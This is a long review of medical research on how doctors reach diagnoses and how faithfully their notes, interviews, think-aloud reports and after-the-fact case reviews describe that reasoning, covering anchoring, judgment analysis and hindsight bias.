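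Counting the history and the sign as separate evidence can overstate the probability of disease. Suppose one child in five with a certain kind of film has bronchiolitis, so the odds are 1 to 4. If a history of fever and cough is three times as common among children with the disease, it raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A sign on the film that is also three times as common among them would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the radiologist saw that sign only because she had read the history, it adds no evidence and the probability is still 43%. Readers can't tell this from her report, because doctors conventionally list the findings first and then introduce the diagnosis with a word like "therefore".

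### Findings that could go either way

Doctors also disagree about what a finding means, and their interpretations tend to fit their diagnoses. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, gave 84 family doctors a case in which some features suggested a heart problem and others a pulled muscle. Those who diagnosed a pulled muscle played down important findings that the others took as evidence of heart trouble. Most of the doctors were fairly or very certain. If asked to explain their diagnoses, the two groups could sincerely have cited the same patient's findings for conflicting conclusions.

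This doesn't show whether the diagnosis altered the reading of the findings or the reverse. In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) had the diagnosis come first. They gave 102 doctors three cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and opened each case with information that favoured one of them. The doctors then read findings that favoured neither and rated which diagnosis each finding supported. Another 36 doctors rated the same findings in random order, outside any case. The first group's ratings leaned towards the diagnosis each doctor already favoured, and leaned further when the doctor believed in it more strongly.

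The third case ended with findings that contradicted the information at the start. Of the doctors who had accepted the early diagnosis, 56% kept it, and those who had distorted the neutral findings most were more likely to do so. Doctors with more than ten years in practice distorted these findings by an average of 1.04 points, compared with 1.78 for the rest. Experience helped less in the X-ray study, where the history influenced experts and residents about equally.

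Unlike these doctors, who couldn't choose which findings they saw, doctors in a clinic choose what to ask. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality*, Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2010) recorded 16 doctors at a Brazilian hospital during appointments and discussions with colleagues, and interviewed some of them afterwards. Once the doctors had a diagnosis in mind, they looked for findings that would confirm it. Contradictory information always came from patients or colleagues, and the doctors first tried to explain it away. One cardiologist remarked that a patient may call himself "short of breath, but is really not dyspnea", although dyspnoea is the medical word for shortness of breath. He may have been right about some patients, since people describe their symptoms loosely. But if he leaves the complaint out of his note, the next doctor can't reconsider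 it. The study was small and focused on complicated cases, so it can't show how common this is.

An early diagnosis also affects which tests a doctor orders, and she can't cite the result of a test she never ordered. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, the triage nurse had mentioned heart failure when recording the reason for the visit. Doctors tested 8.8% of these patients for pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4% of the others, after adjustment for differences between the patients. When they did test these patients, they took 15.5 minutes longer.

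Doctors also diagnosed fewer embolisms on the spot when the patient's record mentioned heart failure, in 0.08% of patients compared with 0.23% of the others. Within 30 days, however, the figures were 1.2% and 1.1%, not a significant difference. It seems that the patients whose record mentioned heart failure were as likely to have a clot as the others but waited longer for a diagnosis.

The nurse's mention of heart failure may not have caused the delay. Patients for whom nurses mentioned it had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor, but their data didn't include everything a doctor would have noticed, such as swelling in both legs. Some patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart trouble had flared up again. The nurse's words also can't explain most of the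 delay, since doctors found only about a fifth of the embolisms at the first visit even when nobody had mentioned heart failure.

Still, the difference in testing would affect what doctors could put in their notes. They tested for BNP, a hormone used to detect worsening heart failure, in 78.0% of visits when the record mentioned heart failure and 71.1% when it did not. BNP is often raised in people with heart failure, even when something else has brought them to hospital. A doctor could therefore truthfully cite a high BNP as evidence for her diagnosis, and her note would contain no evidence against it. In an earlier study of the same hospitals, Ly found that doctors tested more patients for embolism after a recent patient turned out to have one, much as the doctor in the embolism case did.

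### The advantage of diagnosing first

Collecting the findings first might keep a diagnosis from distorting them, but it can also make the diagnosis less accurate. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999), in *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning*, compared two approaches among psychology undergraduates learning to read ECGs. One group listed all the features of a tracing and then used rules to work out the diagnosis. The other guessed the diagnosis and then looked for features to support it. The group that guessed first was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the group that started with the features.

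That comparison was unfair to the students who started with the features, because the researchers took the tracing away before those students made their diagnosis. When they could keep it in a second experiment, their accuracy rose to 49.4%, but the students who diagnosed first still did better, at 61.9%. Perhaps beginners need some idea of what to look for in a tracing. Radiologists seem to benefit too. In most of the earlier studies that Norman and colleagues reviewed in 1992, radiologists who had a history or a tentative diagnosis detected more real abnormalities, sometimes with a few more false alarms. But the information they had was correct, and a wrong suggestion would presumably have done harm.

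Diagnosing before listing the features complicates any demand for faithful explanations. A student who diagnoses first and then writes "these features are present, therefore this is the diagnosis" has reversed the order in which she worked. A teacher could make the explanation faithful by requiring her to work in the order she describes, but she would probably make more mistakes. It would be better to let her diagnose first and say in her explanation that she did.

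### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Specialists disagree about whether this kind of thinking causes most diagnostic errors. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry thinks biases are the main cause. In *Diagnostic Failure*, he writes that gaps in doctors' knowledge are relatively uncommon. In his view, a doctor has nearly always heard of the disease she misses, but doesn't consider it because what he calls "cognitive dispositions to respond" lead her toward other diagnoses.

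Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, seem to support him. They investigated 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety had injured the patient, and 33 patients had died. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and problems with the organisation, such as poor communication, to 65%. The most common single cause was premature closure, when a doctor stops considering alternatives once she has a diagnosis. Lack of knowledge accounted for only about 3% of the cases, according to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*.

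The investigators worked from medical records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors, and they already knew how each case had ended. This weakens their findings as evidence for the theory that biases are to blame. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which defends that theory against Norman, describes the steps of a doctor's reasoning as rarely documented and possibly not apparent "even in the mind of the clinician". If so, the investigators had to infer many of the biases from records and interviews that didn't mention them.

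Bias is also hard to distinguish from a gap in knowledge. In one of the 100 cases, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient who had a bone marrow disorder and a high but stable white blood cell count. The investigators classified this as giving too much weight to a finding. A doctor who didn't know that the disorder could explain the count would have made the same mistake.

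Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, argue that both slow, analytical thinking and fast recognition produce errors. They report that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. A 2024 paper on dual-process models by Norman and colleagues attributes errors to a lack of access to the right knowledge. In a 1988 study by Norman and colleagues, dermatologists diagnosing skin slides took 7.7 seconds on average when they were right and 17.5 when they were wrong. The harder slides probably caused both the delays and the mistakes, so these times don't show that slowing down is useless, but they are evidence against blaming most errors on snap judgments.

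Croskerry and Norman disagree less than they seem to. The emergency doctors in the study by Ly and colleagues all knew what a pulmonary embolism was. If some of them didn't think of it because the nurse had written "heart failure", Croskerry could call this a bias and Norman could call it a failure to access knowledge they had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute about equally to errors, and that training against biases has had inconsistent benefits. The practical disagreement is about what to teach, and on that question the evidence so far favours Norman.

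If Croskerry is right, a colleague who wants to catch an error needs to know how the doctor arrived at embolism and why she stopped there. A list of supporting findings is little help, because the doctor would have produced one whether or not she was biased. "He looks just like last week's patient" would be a useful warning, but she may not know that the resemblance made her think of embolism. She could more easily record what she can observe, such as the circumference of each calf in centimetres, which other diagnoses she considered, and what she checked that might have ruled embolism out.

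If Norman is right, the doctor's explanation can be useful even when it is unfaithful. If she writes that a sore throat is a sign of embolism, a teacher can correct her mistake, whether or not the sore throat influenced her diagnosis. But by Norman's own account, much of what experienced doctors know consists of patients they have seen. From a note that cites only the pulse and calf, the teacher can't learn anything about those patients, or which of them she will remember when she next sees a breathless man.

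## Doctors' stated reasons compared with what moved their decisions

Researchers can learn a good deal about what leads a doctor to a diagnosis by giving her many cases and seeing which details change her answers. They can't learn this from her notes. Psychologists call the method judgment analysis, or policy capturing. Most studies that compare its results with doctors' own explanations concern treatment, usually whether to prescribe a drug, so they provide only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

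### How judgment analysis works

Each piece of information in a case, such as age or cholesterol level, is called a cue. The researcher writes a large set of cases in which the cues vary independently, so patients with diabetes, for example, are about as old and as heavy on average as patients without it. The doctor rates how likely she would be to prescribe for each patient. If she gives clearly higher ratings to those with diabetes, diabetes is probably the reason, because the two groups are otherwise similar.

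Regression makes this comparison for all the cues at once. It finds the formula that comes closest to reproducing one doctor's ratings:

rating = constant + b₁ × cholesterol + b₂ × diabetes + …

To make the weights comparable, researchers express cues and ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread. A weight of 0.38 for cholesterol means that when cholesterol rises by one standard deviation, the doctor's rating rises by 0.38 of a standard deviation. If her ratings have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is 7.6 points. A weight of zero means the cue made no difference, and a negative weight means it made her less likely to prescribe. R-squared is the share of the variation in her ratings that the formula accounts for. When the cues are independent, it equals the sum of the squared weights, so a cue with a weight of 0.38 accounts for about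 14% of the variation.

Finally, the researcher asks the doctor how much each cue influenced her and compares her answers with the weights. The formula only estimates what her ratings depended on, not the steps in her thinking. But when she says that she prescribed because of the patient's diabetes, she is also claiming to know what her decision depended on.

### Ten reasons given, four found

A team of psychologists and a GP (a family doctor) in Plymouth, England, used this method in 1993. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) describes how 35 local GPs each judged 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. A computer showed 13 cues for each patient, and the doctor clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely she was to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards a researcher asked each doctor whether each cue had made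 her more likely to prescribe, less likely, or neither, and had her rate its influence from 0 to 10.

The table compares what 34 doctors said with the weights of the 33 whose ratings the researchers could analyse. Arteriosclerosis is hardening of the arteries, and family history means having relatives with heart disease.

| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe | Doctors with a significant positive weight | Median rating of its influence | Average weight |
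|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 34 of 34 | 31 of 33 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 of 34 | 20 of 33 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Family history | 31 of 34 | 7 of 33 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Arteriosclerosis | 28 of 34 | 6 of 33 | 6 | 0.09 |

The doctors were right about whether cholesterol had influenced their decisions, and mostly right about diabetes, but far more of them said they had used family history and arteriosclerosis than had significant regression weights for those cues. The average doctor said that about ten of the 13 cues had influenced her, while about four had significant weights in the regressions.

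The doctors mostly erred by saying they had used cues whose weights were close to zero. Some cues they said they had used did have large weights, and those they said they had ignored usually had weights close to zero. Chance could explain part of this pattern. About two thirds of all the weights were not significant, so a doctor who picked cues at random and said she had ignored them would have been right about two thirds of the time. But the doctors did better than chance. In her doctoral thesis on the same GPs, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) found that the cues each doctor rated above her own average did have larger weights than the rest, though those weights also varied much more.

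Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors mattered medically but could not weigh so many at once. On this view, a doctor who says she considered the patient's family history is reporting what she learned in medical school, while her decision rests on a few cues.

The doctors' comments on smoking don't fit this account so well, because they depart from the textbook. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which is a standard reason to treat, yet 19 of the 34 said they were less likely to prescribe for smokers. Some thought the drug would be wasted on a smoker, others wanted to withhold it until the patient gave up, and a common view amounted to "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" These doctors volunteered a reason that some of their colleagues would have found objectionable. Smoking did have a significant negative weight in the decisions of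 11 of the 33.

### What "not significant" leaves open

It would be a mistake to conclude that 27 of the 33 doctors ignored arteriosclerosis. A regression estimates each weight with some error, and the size of the error depends on the number of cases (n), the number of cues (k) and R-squared. If the cues are nearly independent and R-squared is 0.4, then:

standard error ≈ √((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1)) = √(0.6 / 116) ≈ 0.07

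The assumed R-squared is realistic, since Harries gives an average of 0.42 for these doctors. A weight normally counts as significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means about 0.14. The analysis will therefore miss a true weight of 0.14 half the time and a true weight of 0.10 about seven times in ten.

A weight of 0.14 is small, but a patient might notice its effect. Suppose again that a doctor's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If she gave family history that weight, she would rate a patient whose parent had heart disease about 7 points higher than one with no affected relatives. Even if she did this throughout the 130 cases and truthfully said so in the interview, she would have an even chance of being counted among the doctors who claimed to use a cue they hadn't used.

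The counts in the table are therefore weaker evidence against the doctors' stated reasons than they seem. If all 33 doctors had given arteriosclerosis a true weight of 0.09, the average, the analysis would have found a significant weight for about eight of them, and it found six. The doctors probably didn't all give it the same weight, because their estimated weights differed widely and one of them relied mainly on arteriosclerosis. But the count alone can't show whether most doctors ignored the cue or used it a little.

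The ratings are better evidence of overclaiming because they don't depend on a threshold. The doctors' median rating for family history was 7, not far below the 9 they gave cholesterol, but its average weight was less than a sixth of cholesterol's. They also gave family history and diabetes the same median rating, although diabetes had more than twice the weight. So even if most of them used family history, they greatly overstated its influence.

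Harries also used a formula built from the doctors' stated ratings to predict their decisions. It accounted for 21% of the variation in a doctor's decisions on average, compared with 42% for the regression. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because the researchers fitted it to the same decisions it had to predict. The usual statistical correction would lower 42% to about 35%, still well above 21%. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.66.

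A formula that gives each cue one fixed weight might also misrepresent a doctor who reasons in a more complicated way. If she considers family history only when cholesterol is borderline, family history will have a low average weight even though it sometimes determines her decision. Harries tested whether such reasoning could explain the overclaiming and concluded that it could not.

### Doctors who were consistent

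Perhaps these GPs had no settled way of deciding, in which case nobody could have described it correctly. When they judged 30 of the cases again about ten months later, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.35. On a second task, about drugs to prevent migraine, it was 0.71. Harries found that the doctors' stated policies and the regressions both predicted decisions better on the migraine task, where the stated policies explained 36% of the variation and the regressions explained 64%. On each task, the stated policies explained at most a little over half as much of the variation as the regressions did, so the gap remained even when the doctors were more consistent.

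Studies of rheumatologists by J. R. Kirwan and his colleagues support the same conclusion. The doctors judged "paper patients", written descriptions of people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* (1983) reports that assessments of paper patients correlated at 0.90 with assessments of the equivalent real patients, which is good evidence that written cases can stand in for real ones, at least for this disease. Kirwan and Currey (1984), in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, asked seven rheumatologists to judge whether each of 50 paper patients had improved or deteriorated, and to do it again a year later. The correlation over the year was 0.70, hardly lower than the 0.76 between repeated judgments on the same occasion, so these specialists had a settled way of judging.

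A third study by Kirwan's group, from 1986, tested whether doctors could describe how they judged. 89 doctors assessed 50 cases of rheumatoid arthritis, each described by ten cues, and then divided 100 points among the cues by importance. According to Harries, who reviewed the earlier research, the regressions accounted for 73% of the variation in the doctors' judgments, their own points for 39%, and a formula that weighted every cue equally for 41%. Equal weights predicted the judgments of 49 of the 89 doctors better than their stated weights did.

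That is the worst result in the review. Stated weights did better than equal weights in most of the studies that compared them. For example, when Fisch and co-authors asked physicians to assess depression in 1981, the figures were 49% for stated weights and 25% for equal weights. So doctors' reports usually contain some information about what moved their decisions, though less than a regression can recover from the decisions themselves.

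### What they looked at

If doctors' ratings don't closely match the cues they used, the ratings might instead match the cues they looked at. Ten months after the first study, 30 of the GPs judged 100 of the same patients again, but the screen showed only the names of the 13 cues. Doctors had to press a button to see each detail, such as a patient's family history. The researchers could then record which cues each doctor looked at, as well as estimate which ones affected the doctor's decisions.

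*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) reports that the doctors' ratings of what influenced them resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not of what affected their decisions. The paper suggests that doctors know how much attention they paid to each piece of information. For example, a GP may look up nearly every patient's family history but decide mainly on cholesterol. When asked what influenced her, she remembers looking at family history and concludes that it affected her decision.

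Many of the doctors searched in a way that could make this mistake more likely. Harries found that 20 of them tended to look at more cues when they ended up more willing to prescribe. She suggests that they were looking for a reason not to prescribe and stopped when they found one. Doctors could feel that a cue is important every time they check whether it rules out treatment, even if it seldom changes their answer.

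Harries thought her results also supported another explanation. Doctors may have a fixed idea of which cues ought to matter, and this could determine both what they look at and what they say afterwards. The doctors had rated the cues about ten months before the researchers recorded what they looked at, so the ratings can't have been memories of that search. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making doctors look at a cue they consider irrelevant, such as the patient's occupation. If doctors base their ratings on memories of what they looked at, they should start to overrate that cue.

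Doctors might also know what they used but be unable to put it into numbers. To test this, the researchers asked 32 GPs to pick out descriptions of their own prescribing policies from a set that included their colleagues'. If the doctors had this hidden knowledge, they should have recognised the policy found by regression more readily than the less accurate one they had stated, but they recognised the two about equally well. This isn't conclusive, because many doctors' policies were similar and hard to tell apart. In two earlier studies by Reilly and Doherty, students picked out their own policies far more often than chance would predict.

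Under both explanations, a doctor can be right about having examined a patient's calf but wrong that the calf led them to suspect an embolism. If the GPs are typical, doctors' statements about what they examined deserve more trust than their statements about what made them suspect a diagnosis.

### The Swedish exception

Backlund, Danielsson and colleagues (2000) studied the same kind of decision in Sweden and reached the opposite conclusion, judging doctors' insight into their own strategies to be good. For *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients*, they posted case descriptions to 60 randomly chosen doctors near Stockholm, and 38 replied. Each judged 40 cases, which were based on real patients and described by eight cues. Most doctors used only two or three cues. Existing coronary heart disease had the greatest influence, followed by cholesterol,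 though one doctor in four did not use heart disease at all, against national guidelines.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Evans and colleagues called the Plymouth GPs' insight "fairly low", while Harries, looking at the same doctors, called the correlation of 0.66 moderately good. Harries adds that the same correlation can be read as a sign of insight because it is well above zero, or of poor insight because it is well below one. The Swedish doctors whose insight was called "good" may therefore have had no more of it than the Plymouth GPs.

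If the Swedish doctors did know themselves better, it may be because their task was easier. A doctor who prescribes to almost everyone with heart disease and to few others would almost certainly notice the pattern. In the experiment on choosing homes by Morris and co-authors, people described their own choices well, and many of them also relied on a single attribute. The Swedish doctors had a shorter list of cues too, which gave them fewer chances to claim one they hadn't used. But the shorter list isn't the whole explanation, because two or three cues out of eight is about the same proportion as four out of 13.

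The Swedish study was also less able to detect small influences. With 40 cases, eight cues and an R-squared of 0.4, the standard error of a weight would be about 0.14, so the study would often miss true weights below about 0.28. Cues also tend to occur together in real patients, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate. Some of the Swedish doctors may therefore have used more than two or three cues, so the study is weak evidence about whether they overstated their use of minor ones. It more strongly supports the claim that doctors can recognise the one or two cues that dominate their decisions, and the Plymouth results for cholesterol agree with that.

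### From prescribing to diagnosing

Prescribing differs from diagnosis because it involves values as well as beliefs. Two GPs can agree that a smoker is likely to have a heart attack and disagree about whether to give him a drug. To separate beliefs from values, Harries asked 36 GPs to judge patients' risk of heart disease in one task and whether to prescribe in another. Risk is a matter of fact, like a diagnosis, and the doctors agreed more about it than about prescribing. But on average they still used only about four cues and overrated some of the others, so overclaiming is not limited to decisions about treatment.

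Judgment analysis also works for diagnosis. Skånér (2004), in *Diagnosing heart failure in primary health care*, had 27 GPs, 22 cardiologists and 21 medical students estimate the probability of heart failure in 40 written cases. Some relied mainly on the size of the heart, some relied mainly on fluid in the lungs, and some weighted the cues more evenly. Those who relied on heart size, about a third of the participants, were the most accurate, and the three groups did not differ much. A medical student would benefit from knowing which cues the best diagnosticians use, and a regression could identify those cues even if the diagnosticians couldn't.

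The Plymouth GPs' task was in one way easier than explaining an ordinary diagnosis. They had to report only on a list of labelled cues, not notice the influence of a patient's posture or of a patient seen last week. But the researcher asked them about all 13 cues in turn, and it is easy to say "yes, a little" to each. A doctor writing a note chooses what to mention, and if she cites only the two findings that seemed most important, she may overclaim less than the GPs did.

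### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon advised having people speak while they work, before they forget or start theorising about themselves. In medicine, this means recording doctors as they talk through a case. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, gave 20 GPs six cases, adding information in stages, and classified each remark by whether it favoured prescribing. The doctors seemed to be looking for arguments for and against treatment. Some treated smoking as a reason to prescribe and others as a reason not to; the same split had appeared in the Plymouth regressions.

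To check whether the remarks were meaningful, the researchers asked half of the doctors to rate how inclined they were to prescribe as each new screen appeared. *General practitioners' decision-making on drug treatment of hypercholesterolaemia* (Backlund, 2003) reports that the remarks and the ratings moved in similar ways. This is some evidence that the remarks were meaningful, since a doctor would have had no reason to change her ratings in step with empty remarks. But both came from the same person at the same moment. If a doctor says "his father had a heart attack, so I'd treat" and her rating rises, the father's illness may have raised it, or she may have already leaned towards treatment and cited the illness to justify it.

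Speaking during the task has one clear advantage over the interview: a doctor can mention something the researcher never thought to ask about. When Skånér had 15 GPs think aloud about possible heart failure, they often considered the patient's other diseases, although the guidelines did not mention these. The recordings also showed that the doctors didn't use the heart ultrasound in a third of their judgments, although they used it more than any other information.

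A recording can't show how much each cue counted. A doctor who mentions both cholesterol and family history hasn't said which one decided the matter, and six cases are too few to work it out. Harries notes that people thinking aloud have also mentioned cues that turned out to be statistically unimportant, just as they do in interviews. Some people also say very little. When doctors in one experiment talked through decisions about prescribing a steroid, their transcripts ranged from a single sentence to three pages.

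Thinking aloud is least informative about recognition. For instance, seven medical students and four doctors trained in radiology thought aloud while they looked for fractures in X-rays of children's elbows. Both groups sometimes announced an immediate overall impression, but the doctors did so more often. The doctors also searched the image methodically and applied rules more often. They didn't refer to earlier cases significantly more than the students did, although Norman and Brooks's research suggests that experienced doctors rely on such cases a good deal. Four doctors are too few for a conclusive comparison, but the result is what one would expect if doctors match new patients to old ones without noticing.

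Some researchers have used brain imaging to study reasoning that doctors can't describe. In *Neural basis of nonanalytical reasoning expertise during clinical evaluation*, Durning, Costanzo and colleagues (2015) scanned 17 experienced internists and 10 new doctors while they answered 32 multiple-choice questions, most of them about the likely diagnosis. Participants had up to a minute to read each case and seven seconds to choose an answer, then spent 14 seconds silently reflecting on how they had reached it. The researchers subtracted brain activity during reflection from activity during answering and treated the remainder as fast, non-analytical reasoning. In several regions at the front of the brain, the experienced doctors showed less of this activity than the new ones, which the researchers interpreted as greater efficiency.

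Durning and colleagues assume, but don't show, that the subtraction isolates fast reasoning. Participants could have reached a diagnosis while reading the case, before the answering phase began. Reading the options and pressing a button during that phase would also produce brain activity, and areas that control movement were among those that stood out. Even if the method did isolate fast reasoning, it couldn't show whether the account a doctor gave herself during reflection was true. Durning and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that doctors can't reliably put fast reasoning into words.

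A later study, *Thinking fast or slow?* (2020), scanned 16 experienced neurologists as they diagnosed straightforward cases, which should invite recognition, and ambiguous ones, which should need analysis. The active brain regions did not differ markedly between the two kinds of case, though some regions were more strongly connected during the ambiguous ones. If the same regions are active either way, a scan is unlikely to show whether a particular doctor recognised an embolism or diagnosed it by analysis.

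A more direct test would combine thinking aloud with judgment analysis. Researchers would record what a doctor says about a case, then change a cue she called decisive and show her the case again some weeks later, mixed in with others. If she said she suspected an embolism because of the swollen calf, but suspects one just as strongly when the calf is normal, her explanation was probably wrong. The researchers would need many pairs of cases, because doctors sometimes change their minds about identical cases. Remembering the first version could also affect a doctor's second judgment and make the comparison unreliable.

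## Case write-ups and reviews made after the outcome is known

Outside research, colleagues, students and investigators learn how a doctor reached a diagnosis from what she or someone else wrote about it, often later and for another purpose. Hardly anyone asks her to think aloud or to judge 130 imaginary patients, as researchers do.

| Account | Who gives it, and for whom | When | Does the author know the answer? |
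|---|---|---|---|
| Patient note | The treating doctor, for colleagues, billing staff and perhaps a court | During or soon after the visit | Usually not yet |
| Published case report | Usually the treating doctors, for other doctors | After the case is over | Yes |
| Clinicopathological conference | An outside expert, for an audience of doctors | After pathologists have settled the diagnosis | Usually not, but the organisers do |
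| Review after an error | A senior colleague or investigator, for the hospital | After the error has come to light | Yes |

### Notes, case reports and conferences

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes the four parts of the usual patient note, in order: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes or measures, her interpretation, and her plan. The doctor in the embolism case thought of a clot within seconds, but the format puts the clot in the third part of her note, after the pulse and the calf. She could follow the format correctly and still mislead readers about how she reached the diagnosis.

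In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) call notes a "compressed, selective externalization" of a doctor's thinking, shaped partly by workflow, billing and lack of time. Unresolved worries and vague impressions stay in the doctor's head even when the record looks complete. The researchers started with this view of notes rather than drawing it from their survey, which asked 39 physicians how they reason and what they write down.

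Doctors can have trouble finding their own thinking in the record. For *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* (2020), Yin, Gheissari and colleagues interviewed 12 hospitalists, doctors who treat patients in hospital, about how they check their own work. One said that an admission note might contain the wrong diagnosis because the doctor didn't understand the case until the second or third day. This doctor said there was no clear way "to mark where it was in the chart that you had your breakthrough", so finding it took a lot of searching. Another complained that nobody would tell them if a patient they had diagnosed with pneumonia turned out to have an embolism.

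A series of notes still has an advantage over the other accounts, because the doctor wrote most of them before she knew how the case would end. If she wrote "pneumonia" on Monday and "embolism" on Wednesday, a reader can tell that she changed her mind in between and can look up which results had arrived. The reader can't tell which of those results, if any, changed her mind.

Doctors who write case reports know the diagnosis before they start writing, and they choose the details that bear on it. They may reduce three days of treatment for the wrong disease to a clause. This does little harm if the purpose is to help other doctors recognise the disease. *M-CARE* (2026), which proposes similar reports on the misbehaviour of AI models, notes that doctors first recognised AIDS through a cluster of case reports about unusual infections in previously healthy young men. Readers needed to see the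 pattern of infections, and they could do so without knowing what each doctor had first suspected.

A clinicopathological conference seems closer to a record of thought. An expert reasons aloud about a difficult case, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published such conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. According to *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), the published versions are lightly edited transcripts, and the expert has only the patient's history and preliminary test results. She risks being wrong in front of her colleagues, which doctors don't when they write case reports.

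But her position is very different from that of a doctor with a new patient. She knows that the case has an answer and that the organisers probably chose it because it was unusual. Someone else has already decided which legs to examine and which findings to mention, and she can prepare her argument in advance. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected 7,102 of these conferences for *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, and describe them as demonstrating "an idealized process of expert reasoning rather than real-life diagnosis". When they chose conferences for an experiment, they excluded any in which the expert had known the diagnosis or helped to treat the patient, so readers can't always assume that the expert didn't know the answer.

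### How the answer changes the account

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely. Knowing the outcome also changed which details of the story they considered relevant, and they were largely unaware of this. The change in what seems relevant is a particular problem for explanations. Once a doctor knows that her patient had a clot, the swollen calf will seem important to her, even if she paid it little attention at the time.

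In 1981, the psychologist Hal Arkes and his co-authors tested 75 physicians for hindsight bias. The physicians read about a 37-year-old bartender with a hot, swollen knee, followed a few days later by the same trouble in his other knee and one wrist. They then divided 100% among four possible diagnoses. Those who read only the case gave an average of 44% to Reiter's syndrome, a joint inflammation that follows an infection, 29% to gout, and 27% to hepatitis and arthritis after a streptococcal infection combined. Four other groups read the same case with an opening sentence that named one of the diseases as the diagnosis, and the researchers asked them for independent estimates.

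The opening sentence made no clear difference when it named Reiter's syndrome or gout, but when it named one of the two less likely diseases, physicians favoured that disease two to three times as much as those who hadn't seen an answer. This is worrying for case reports, because doctors often write them when a diagnosis is surprising.

Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, studied 160 physicians and trainees at four real clinicopathological conferences. Half estimated the probability of five diagnoses before hearing the answer. The other half heard the answer first, then gave the estimates they thought they would have made without it. The correct diagnosis was rated most probable by 30% of those who didn't know the answer and 50% of those who did. If the two halves were equally able, about two in five of those who thought they would have got it right were mistaken.

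Less experienced physicians showed the bias throughout, while more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases. This seems odd given the 1981 result, in which only the unlikely answers produced an effect. Perhaps experienced physicians who hear the answer to a hard case know that they would have missed it.

Outcomes also affect how doctors judge each other's work. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) reports a study in which 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases of patient harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they did the reverse. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

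A recent Dutch study had a similar result. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 emergency doctors and GPs to judge the care of imaginary patients. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% considered the care adequate if they read that the patient had done well, 84% if they read nothing about the outcome, and 44% if they read that the patient had done badly. Doctors who read of a bad outcome also estimated the risk of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who read nothing about the outcome. In a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Reviewers may therefore be least reliable when judging decisions that were reasonable but open to criticism, and hospitals probably review many of those.

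Some retrospective accounts still have value. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, with a correlation of 0.17. That would mean knowing the outcome explains about 3% of the variation in people's judgments. The effects on ratings of care look much larger, but those raters were judging whether someone had acted well rather than whether the outcome was foreseeable.

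### The cognitive autopsy

Croskerry, who believes that biases cause most diagnostic errors, has a method he calls a cognitive autopsy for finding those biases after an error. A reviewer who knows the research on biases documents the conditions in the department on the day of the error and asks the doctors and nurses what contributed to it. The reviewer then leads the doctor responsible through a "guided reflection" on her own thinking.

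Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, applied this method to 30 errors in emergency medicine. They identified 168 occurrences of bias, or five to six per case, but only five definite gaps in knowledge. The most common bias was anchoring, or relying too heavily on a first impression. They even worked out the order in which the biases appeared. Anchoring tended to come early, and confirmation bias, the search for evidence that supports one's view, late.

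This is a lot of detail to recover about thoughts that nobody recorded. Croskerry and Campbell admit that they have "no tangible proof" that any of the biases occurred, and call them all probable. But they argue that psychologists have defined each bias precisely, so a reviewer should be able to match a doctor's behaviour to the right one.

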